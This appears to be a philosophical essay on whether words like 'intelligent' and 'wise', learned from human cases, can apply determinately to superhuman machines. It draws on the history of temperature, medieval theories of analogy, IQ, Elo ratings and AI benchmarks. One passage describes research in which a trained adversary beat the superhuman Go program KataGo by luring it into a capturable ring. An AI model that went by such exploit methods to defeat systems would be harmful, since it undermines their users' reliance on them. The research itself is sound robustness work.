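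People could tell that Wedgwood's scale was wrong even without a good thermometer for the range. The chemist John Frederic Daniell pointed out that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, as everyone who works with silver crucibles knows, so Wedgwood's scale couldn't be right in putting its melting point at over four times red heat. People also tried other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the amount of ice that a hot object melts. These mostly put the melting point of silver between 1,700 and 2,200°F, while Wedgwood's figure was 4,717°F and the modern value is about 1,763°F. NYU's notes report Chang's view that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other". Claude Pouillet found a similar agreement at the cold end in 1837, when six alcohol thermometers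 and an electrical thermometer that he had checked against an air thermometer all gave a freezing point for mercury close to −40.5°C.

The kinetic theory, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, later explained what all these instruments were measuring. According to this theory, the average energy of motion of the molecules in a gas, ½mv², equals (3/2)kT, where m and v are a molecule's mass and speed, k is a constant, and T is the temperature counted from absolute zero. Norsen thinks that only this theory gave "twice as hot" a definite meaning, which is twice the average energy of motion.

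A deeper definition followed from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on entropy. The entropy S of a thing is k log g, where g is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Temperature is dE/dS, the energy needed to raise the entropy by one unit. In a simple gas of N atoms with total energy E, g grows as E to the power 3N/2. So S is (3N/2)k log E plus a constant, dS/dE is 3Nk/(2E), and T is E divided by (3/2)Nk, which is the kinetic formula again. But the new definition also covers things that have no molecules, such as radiation. An 1892 encyclopedia still described the temperature of empty space as meaningless, because "only where matter is can a true temperature exist". Physicists now routinely speak of the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space.

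The temperature at the centre of the Sun can also be measured in two ways. Fiorentini and Ricci's *Nuclear reactions in the Sun after SNO and KamLAND* uses neutrinos, particles that escape from the core. The number of one type of neutrino depends on roughly the twentieth power of the temperature, so a centre one per cent hotter would emit about 22 per cent more of them. The measured number gives 15.7 million kelvin. The Sun's vibrations, which depend on the speed of sound inside it, give 15.8 million. Both methods rely on models of the Sun, so they aren't wholly independent, but they use very different kinds of data.

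### Bridgman's warning

The physicist Percy Bridgman held a view that supports Premise 2. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke. In a 1927 book, he concluded that by a concept we mean only the operations we use to measure it. On this view, saying that a star is a hundred thousand light years away is a different kind of statement from saying that a goal post is a hundred metres away, because nobody can lay a ruler to the star. Scientists may keep the same word if the old and new operations give the same numbers wherever both work, but only as a convenience. Bridgman also warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". This applies to "wise", since we can say "a thousand times wiser than Solomon" as easily as "a little wiser than my uncle".

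In *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), Chang accepts the warning but not the theory of meaning behind it. Wedgwood's first scale had no link to Fahrenheit, and this left some people dissatisfied because they had good reasons to think that the kiln had more of the same thing as the soup. If meaning were nothing but measurement, the missing link should not have mattered. A pot reaches kiln heat through ordinary heating, gets hotter when more fuel is burned, and cools in the ordinary way when taken out. On Chang's view, a concept has a secure "net of uses" in its original range, and people extend it by building another such net in an adjacent range and connecting the two.

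The history of temperature shows that premise 2 is false as a general rule. People formed the concept from their sensations, yet it applies determinately to the centre of the Sun. A defender of the premise could reply that the original concept, "feels hot", never applied there, and that physicists replaced it with a different one. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't rescue the argument. If the concept of intelligence has a successor related to it as temperature is to felt warmth, then claims about superintelligence can be determinate in terms of that successor, and most people who make such claims would be content with that.

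Whether intelligence has such a descendant is a separate question. Norsen points out that scientists who thought heat was a fluid and those who thought it was motion agreed about the temperatures of particular objects. They could therefore argue about what temperature is and be sure they were discussing the same thing. By contrast, the philosophers who disputed in 2026 whether machines had reached human-level intelligence disagreed even about the machines that already existed.

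### Underlying kinds and jobs

Philosophers have several accounts of how a word gets beyond its first examples, and they give different verdicts on "intelligent".

Saul Kripke developed an account of how proper names refer, and Hilary Putnam extended it to words for kinds. As Norsen summarises it, a speaker points at a sample and says, "by 'X' I mean this and everything like it", where being like the sample means sharing its inner nature. Wheeler's comparison of intelligence with water applies this account to Turing. If this is right, a concept applies to anything that shares the inner nature of the first samples, however much it differs from them in other ways.

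Norsen objects that the account doesn't explain which likeness counts. Temperature has two candidates for its inner nature, average energy of motion and dE/dS, and there seems to be no reason to choose one over the other. Norsen thinks that people's initial background knowledge, such as that cold things warm up near hot ones, helped determine what they were talking about. The problem is worse for intelligence. Suppose someone points at Marie Curie and says, "By 'intelligent' I mean this and everything like it." That could mean everything that has a brain, everything that solves hard problems, or everything that solves them the way she did. There may also be no single nature to find. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and if "intelligent" is similar, a machine could have a lot of one ingredient and none of another.

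Other words pick out a job that anything may do. A mousetrap is any device that catches mice, whether it's made of wood, steel or glue. Functionalist philosophers think mental words work this way, so that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it's made of. "Intelligent" might then cover anything that reliably finds ways to reach goals in unfamiliar circumstances. Humans may have defined that job, but there can still be a definite answer to whether something else does it, just as it's true that cranes lift more than any weightlifter.

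The drawback is that a job description can apply to a machine without leaving any room for the machine to be vastly better than us. Once a trap catches every mouse in the house, no other trap can catch more there. A heart that pumped a thousand times as hard as yours would burst the arteries, so it wouldn't be a better heart. There seems to be plenty of room to surpass us at proving theorems, but perhaps not at putting a nervous guest at ease.

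### New cases that call for a decision

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many words apply to things that share no single feature. Chess, football, patience and throwing a ball against a wall are all games, but they resemble one another only as members of a family do, some sharing one feature and some another. Friedrich Waismann, who knew Wittgenstein's work, added the idea of *open texture*. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, states the general claim that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that we define gold in contrast to some other metals, which "suffices for our present needs", and don't notice the other directions in which we have left it undefined.

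A word can fail to settle a new case without being vague. "Mother" was clear until doctors could take an egg from one woman and place the embryo in another, while a third planned to bring up the child. No hidden fact determines which of them is *the* mother. Somebody has to decide, and a definition that works for inheritance law may work badly for a doctor asking about hereditary disease.

On this account, we would have to decide whether to apply our concepts to a sufficiently strange machine. Suppose a machine settles a border dispute that diplomats had failed to resolve for fifty years, but can't see why a gift from the winning side would insult the losers. We could call the machine socially skilled, refuse to, or divide the term into two senses. Nothing in our past use of "socially skilled" would make one of these choices correct.

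This is probably the best support available for premise 2, but it has two limits. First, open texture concerns the directions in which nobody has defined a word, and going a long way in a familiar direction need not make it unclear whether the word applies. A mountain of gold, for example, is still gold. Waismann did wonder whether we should still call a creature a "cat" if it grew to a gigantic size, but it is puzzling more because cats don't grow like that than because of its size. Second, the indeterminacy lasts only until people decide whether the word applies.

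Ben-Yami (2025) criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about what we can know. If we hesitate to call a machine wise because we haven't seen enough of how its advice turns out, the problem is a lack of evidence rather than a defect in the meaning of "wise".

### Is God wise in the sense that Socrates was?

Medieval theologians faced an extreme form of this problem. They had learned the word "wise" from people, and they wanted to say that God is wise. But they also held that God has no parts and is outside time, and so doesn't have wisdom the way Socrates did, as a quality he acquired and could lose. Their debate is the oldest detailed treatment of how a word learned from humans could be true of a mind far beyond them. This question about meaning doesn't depend on whether God exists, and asking it about machines doesn't imply that they are godlike.

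The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* distinguishes three ways of using a word. A word is *univocal* if it has the same sense each time, like "animal" said of a human being and an ox. It is *equivocal* if its senses are unconnected, as when Latin speakers used *canis* for a barking dog, a sea creature and a constellation. It is *analogical* if its senses are different but related, and the stock example is "healthy". A dog is healthy because it has health, its food is healthy because it causes health in the dog, and its urine is healthy because it is a sign of that health.

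The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides took the strictest view. He held that "wise" said of God shares no meaning with "wise" said of a person, and that we can only say what God is not. On this view, calling God wise means that God is not ignorant. Such denials are unlikely to be wrong, but they tell us little. Saying that a machine never loses its temper, forgets a promise or flatters anyone would tell us little about its wisdom, because the same is true of a stone.

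Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that words such as "wise" apply to God and to people analogically, with related but different meanings. If the meanings were unrelated (purely equivocal), nobody could make an intelligible claim about God, and they could not be identical (univocal) because God's way of being wise is too different from ours. Hochschild explains that Aquinas counted "lion", "stone" and "sun" as metaphors when people say them of God, but not "good", "just" or "wise". Aquinas drew this distinction because he believed that causes produce things like themselves and that God causes whatever wisdom people have, which makes human wisdom a poor likeness of God's.

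Aquinas concluded from this that the things we learn a word from need not be the things it primarily applies to. In his view, people learn "wise" from other people, but once they understand where human wisdom comes from, they see that the word applies primarily to God and only secondarily to Socrates. Someone could therefore accept premise 1 of the calibration argument, at least as a story about learning, and still think that the best example of wisdom lies far outside the cases they learned from.

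But Aquinas could say this because of the causal link, and a machine has no such link to us. If anything, the causation runs the other way, since developers train language models on what people have written. That is more like the case of the dog's food. We call a book of proverbs wise because wise people wrote it, or because it makes its readers a little wiser, though the book itself has no wisdom. A machine could be wise in this borrowed sense, but it's hard to see how that could make it *wiser than everybody*, since calling food healthy doesn't compare its health with a dog's.

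At one stage Aquinas tried a solution based on proportions. A spring is to a river as a point is to a line, which is why Latin speakers could call both a *principium*, or origin. Similarly, God might be related to God's wisdom as we are related to ours. The encyclopedia calls this solution deeply flawed because God's relation to wisdom is so unlike ours, which was the original problem. Describing a machine as "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" also relies on a proportion and has the same weakness.

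A generation after Aquinas, John Duns Scotus argued that at least some of these words must have one shared meaning. He counted a word as univocal if affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction. His main argument concerned "being". You can be sure that something exists without knowing whether it is a thing in its own right, like Socrates, or a feature of a thing, like his beard's being grey. So you must have a concept of being that is neutral between the two. One could argue the same way about "wise". Someone who gets excellent letters from an unknown adviser may be sure that the adviser is wise without knowing whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

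Being sure that a word applies doesn't guarantee a shared concept. Someone who hears that there is a bat in the cupboard can be sure that there's a bat but unsure whether it is the animal or the kind used in cricket, even though the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Scotus also made only a modest claim for shared concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus*, they fit God only to the extent that creatures resemble God, which falls far short of what God is. A word in its ordinary sense can therefore be true of a superior mind and still leave out most of what is remarkable about that mind.

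The dispute mattered for reasoning because an inference can fail when a word changes meaning. The Latin word *canis* can mean a dog or a constellation, so the fact that dogs bark doesn't imply that the constellation does. Similarly, if wise people don't make promises they can't keep, and a machine is wise, we can infer that the machine won't make such promises only if "wise" means the same, or nearly enough the same, in both cases. If Maimonides' view held for machines, calling one wise would give us no reason to expect anything in particular from it.

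### Leaving out the human parts

Cappelen and Dever address a related problem by revising the theory of meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they ask whether the outputs of AI systems mean anything, and whether people and machines can share concepts. When a bank's program labels an applicant a bad risk, for example, is the label about creditworthiness, or is it just a number? They start from externalism, the view, held by Kripke and Putnam, that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. They conclude that existing externalist theories are "excessively anthropocentric", and Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe their response as building more abstract versions of the features that don't suit machines.

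Kripke's account of names might extend from people to programs. On this account, parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. A program may have no such intentions. But perhaps intention is only the human way of keeping a word tied to its object, and some other reliable link could also keep it tied. The theory would then require a reliable link but not an intention.

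Cappelen and Dever ask what a machine's words mean, whereas premise 2 is about whether our words are true of the machine. Their method is still fairly easy to apply to premise 2. We can take whatever theory explains why "intelligent" applies to people, find the parts that are there only because people were the examples, and replace them with something more general.

One objection is that machines may mean things in a way too foreign for any abstraction from the human way to capture. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* is exploratory and argues only that AI systems could have contents no human has, and could need a fundamentally different theory of how they come to have them. It is also hard to know how much to abstract. We could keep so many human features that we exclude machines by accident, or drop so many that thermostats count as intelligent. For temperature, physicists used agreement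 between instruments to learn which features they could drop, but it's not clear what would play that part for intelligence.

### Temperature, health or beauty?

So premise 2 depends on what kind of concept intelligence is. If intelligence is like temperature, its various signs reflect one underlying quantity, and a machine could have far more of that quantity than any human.

Health is different because no single quantity underlies it. Doctors can often judge objectively that one patient is healthier than another, but health involves the heart, lungs, joints and much else. Someone with an excellent heart and ruined knees is not clearly more or less healthy than someone with a ruined heart and excellent knees. It is also unclear what being a thousand times healthier than an Olympic rower would mean, beyond never falling ill. If intelligence is like health, some comparisons between humans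 and machines will be true, but claims that machines are vastly more intelligent may often have no definite meaning.

Beauty, on many accounts, is response-dependent, and a concept of that sort copes badly with machines that surpass their judges.

To find out which kind of case they were dealing with, Wedgwood's critics used several unrelated methods to measure temperatures in the range where the old instruments failed, and checked whether the results agreed. Researchers could try the same with measures of ability, and the answer could differ between abilities. Mathematical skill might turn out to be like temperature even if wisdom is more like health.

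## Measuring ability above the human range

Measuring a machine that surpasses humans requires a scale that extends above the human range. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had a similar problem when his kiln was too hot for a mercury thermometer and he needed a scale that covered higher temperatures. IQ, the best-known scale of mental ability, does not help because an IQ score is a rank within the human population, and there are no ranks above the top human. Chess ratings have no such limit, but they measure something much narrower.

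### An IQ of 6,455

Psychologists try out an IQ test on a large sample of people, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell curve. The average becomes 100, and each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) becomes 15 points:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations a person scores above the average. At z = 2 the IQ is 130, and about one person in 44 scores at least that high. Such a score is *norm-referenced*, meaning it shows only a person's place within a tested population.

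The IQ formula has no upper limit, but a score above about 195 doesn't describe anyone's place among living people. On a bell curve, that is the score of the top person in eight billion, about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores. Only about one person in 32,000 would reach 160, so a publisher who tries out a test on three thousand people probably won't find one.

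In the 2014 book, Bostrom imagines that we somehow establish that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. That score is 424 standard deviations above the human average. A population would need roughly 10^39,000 people before it was likely to contain anyone who scored that high.

Bostrom's own objection is that we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do. IQ scores are informative because we know what they correlate with. People with an IQ of 130, for example, are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. Nobody has such data for a score of 6,455. We wouldn't even know that the AI had the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. Instead of using scores, Bostrom therefore lists tasks, such as hacking and technology research, at which a superintelligence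 would greatly excel.

Counting correct answers instead of ranking people would solve the first problem, but not Bostrom's. If a machine got every question right, we still wouldn't know what else it could do.

### Why one test predicts another

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. The *general factor*, or *g*, is a statistical summary of these correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. The *g* factors obtained from different sets of tests are nearly the same, with correlations above 0.95.

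The general factor of intelligence, g, is derived from correlations between people's scores on different tests, so it describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and therefore no g, however clever everyone was. The correlations also don't show what causes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, while Godfrey Thomson replied that different tests may simply draw on overlapping sets of small processes. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the everyday words "smart" and "stupid" also come from differences among human thinkers.

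Correlations like these depend on how the test-takers are built. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. But a cheap computer can repeat a million digits and still fail the other tests.

The technical name for what is missing here is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a standard model of a test question:

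Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ is the hidden trait the test is meant to measure. λᵢ measures how strongly the trait affects the answer, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant between two groups if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. The digit question is not invariant between people and computers, because its λ is positive for people but about zero for computers. A high score is therefore evidence of general ability in a person but little evidence of it in a computer.

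Psychologists check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to each group and comparing the estimates. The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models took a standard questionnaire. The language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not cluster into the five traits found in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

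Ability tests may carry over to machines better than personality questionnaires do, since a reasoning puzzle has a right answer and "I am outgoing" doesn't. Researchers still need to check whether they carry over. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models' results on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, poorly predicted which models people preferred or which did well at practical language tasks.

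Language models also have a general factor. Krakauer treated models as the test-takers and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people. Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies tune them to well-known benchmarks.

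The factor may be weakening as models specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent after models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024. The later group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence.

People and models may each have a general factor, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, thinks the two correlate only poorly, and that this is why AI systems look so uneven to us. A bat scientist could similarly complain that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". If Lewis is right, an excellent IQ test result does not justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues.

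### An exam that stops at the well-educated adult

One way to avoid inferring one ability from another is to test a machine on all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

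*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with stating exactly whom the machine has to match, which many definitions of AGI don't do. It also notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a machine may wait for a person to prompt it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could earn nine points for speed even if it couldn't retain anything it learned, and it seems odd to call that progress towards general intelligence.

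The main difficulty in measuring a machine that surpasses humans is that the scores have a maximum. GPT-5 already had all ten points in mathematics, so a machine that settled every open question in the subject would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to measure human-level AI, not a superhuman combination of everybody's skills. Their list of abilities also includes little of what makes superintelligence hard to describe. Understanding other people's mental states is one of five parts of "on-the-spot reasoning", and wisdom isn't on the list.

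### Order, distance and multiples

Scales differ in which comparisons their numbers allow. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like places in a race, where the runner-up may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. On an *interval* scale, equal steps are equal differences. Warming from 1°C to 2°C is as big a change as warming from 20°C to 21°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say "twice as much".

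Testers produce IQ scores by turning ranks into points on a bell curve. Only this conversion makes IQ look like an interval scale, with the step from 85 to 100 as long as the step from 130 to 145. It's as if race officials threw away the runners' times, kept their places, and made up new times that followed a bell curve. Lewis calls the equality of the two steps true "by stipulation".

A measurement with a true zero doesn't automatically solve the problem. If you get six sums right and I get four, your score is 50 per cent higher, but you aren't necessarily 50 per cent better at mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this was 293 minutes, and for the next version, Opus 4.6, it was 719. Lewis points out that if ability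 were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the time people take on a task grows exponentially with how hard they find it, so a steady gain in ability looks like exponential growth when measured in minutes of human time. This measure may still be useful to an employer who pays by the hour.

Different claims about superintelligence need different kinds of scale. "Wiser" needs only a ranking, while "a thousand times wiser" needs a ratio scale. Bostrom's 2014 definition uses "greatly exceeds", which falls between the two because it requires some sense of which gaps are large. People can often judge that without units. Lewis gives the example that the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. A similarly rough judgement about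 machines would be enough for Bostrom's definition, if anyone could make one.

### Ratings that go on upwards

Chess players have a scale that works above the human range. It is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A leads by 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or 0.91. Two such steps make a lead of 800 points and an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 0.99. In terms of odds, each 400 points multiplies A's advantage by ten.

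This lets us chain comparisons. Suppose one program scores 0.91 against the world champion, a second scores 0.91 against the first, and a third scores 0.91 against the second. The third is then 1,200 points above the champion, with an expected score of 0.999 against them, even if the two have never played. Nobody has to understand the third program's moves, because games between superhuman programs can show which plays better even if human judges can't tell.

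Elo ratings even conceal a ratio scale. If we write s for 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

E = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. A strength of zero means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. On the Elo scale, that is a gain of about 120 points.

But only the odds of winning clearly double. The best chess programs practically never lose to a human, but Lewis doubts that we would call them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. They also draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from lopsided positions. If two programs both played perfectly, neither program's rating could rise any further. Bostrom dismisses Elo ratings because nobody's main worry about a superintelligence is whether it will win at chess.

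### The Go program that lost to a trick

Chaining assumes *transitivity*, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. The Elo formula makes a stricter assumption, that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. Rock, paper, scissors violates both assumptions. Rock always loses to paper, but a tournament among the three would give them equal ratings, which would predict an even contest.

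A Go program can be stronger than any human and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and a free program called KataGo later also became stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring without KataGo detecting the danger.

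The attacker was otherwise bad at Go. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the amateurs beat the attacker. By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97 per cent score against KataGo would rate it about 600 points above KataGo and far above every human. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the same trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

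KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

KataGo still beats practically everyone who plays in the normal way, so it would be hasty to conclude that it was never superhuman. But the example undermines the idea that one number describes its strength against every opponent. A chain of ratings is therefore more trustworthy when each player has faced many different opponents, including some who were looking for a weakness. The same caution would apply to a machine negotiator that had outperformed everyone in ordinary disputes.

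### Questions as opponents

Most abilities don't involve an opponent, but *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, treats the questions as opponents. In its simplest form, a person of ability X answers a question of difficulty Y correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(Y − X))

Lewis and *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) both note that this is the Elo formula in different units. A right answer counts as a win for the person against the question, and a wrong answer as a loss. Nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is, because a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results.

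Test-takers do not all need to answer the same questions either. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results connect the two tests, much as Wedgwood used a piece of silver to connect mercury with clay. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out, the method assumes that a single ability underlies all the answers and that, among test-takers of the same ability, getting one question right does not make another right answer more likely.

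The research group Epoch AI uses this theory to combine many benchmarks into one Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

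Epoch AI defines its Capabilities Index without reference to any human population. It fixed the scale by setting one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and another, GPT-5, at 150, and it states that the index has no maximum. So a general scale of ability can leave out the human average. Adding people to the scale is harder. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does so, but calls it "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. No single number can describe the difficulty of such a benchmark for both, so the paper rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

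The distances on the index are also open to dispute. Epoch says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that these distances come from the assumed S-shaped curve, and that other curves fit the data about as well. If different benchmarks can have differently shaped curves, the data determine only the order of the models. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues (2025), whose paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* underlies the index, concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. These objections cast doubt on measurements of how much better one model is than another, but much less on the claim that it is better.

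### When the questions run out

A scale without a maximum still needs questions hard enough to separate the strongest models. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of 99.9 per cent for a model at 180 on the index and practically 100 for one at 280, so their scores wouldn't show which was more capable. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years.

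Even very hard benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The best AI score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 per cent, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Any AI that is better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra can now outscore it by at most 2.4 percentage points.

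The mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers. Making that kind of exam harder can't take it far beyond its examiners' abilities. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this limit by using 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The machine has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent.

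Human opinion still plays a part in this benchmark. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, picked the 68 from 652 open problems because he thought them important and difficult, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls this approach "highly subjective". A machine that judged other problems more interesting would get no credit for working on them. But Bloom's opinion does not affect whether a proof is correct, and a proof can use ideas that he had never thought of.

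Chess has the same advantage. A checkmate counts whether or not anyone watching understands how it came about. Chatbot Arena, a website that rates language models, asks people to vote for the better of two answers. Ratings from votes can use the same mathematics as chess ratings, but the voters decide who wins. If both answers are beyond the voters' understanding, the better one may not win, and the ratings start to measure which machine pleases people more. A scale that goes reliably beyond human ability therefore needs contests or tasks whose scoring doesn't depend on human opinion. This is difficult for social skill, because many tests take their correct answers from what most people, or a panel of experts, chose.

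## Definitions of intelligence that leave humans out

A computer can check a machine's proof without anybody's opinion, but people decided that mathematics belongs in a test of intelligence. Some researchers have tried to take people out of that decision too. If somebody could define intelligence without mentioning any human ability, premise 1 of the argument from human calibration would be false of the resulting concept, and it would hardly matter how far a machine was from the human cases.

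The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They wanted one measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with a group. Legg and Hutter looked for what well-known definitions of human intelligence had in common, settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined that ability mathematically.

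### Every environment a computer could simulate

In their framework, an agent (anything that acts) takes turns with an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but this can represent almost any goal, since one environment may reward winning at chess and another getting out of a maze. Psychologists similarly use food as a reward when they test rats in mazes, because they can't explain the task to the rats.

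In one example game, somebody keeps tossing two coins. The agent guesses how many will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they strongly favour heads, a clever agent will notice this after a while and start guessing two.

An agent's score in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. These include noughts and crosses, chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical world, along with infinitely many worlds that nobody would care about.

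Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so simpler ones count for more. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

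Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is its complexity, and the sum runs over all the environments.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58, but that answer earns no points. Legg and Hutter chose their weights so that agents that use Occam's razor do well on average.

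Intelligent agents don't always do well. Suppose a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins you the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person will say "yes" again, but the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A very dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter think "yes" was still the more intelligent answer, which is why their measure depends on success across many environments rather than in any single one.

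To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 3 and 5 and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0.

A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116

B: 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.094

A comes out ahead, although B is perfect in the more complex environment and A is nearly useless there.

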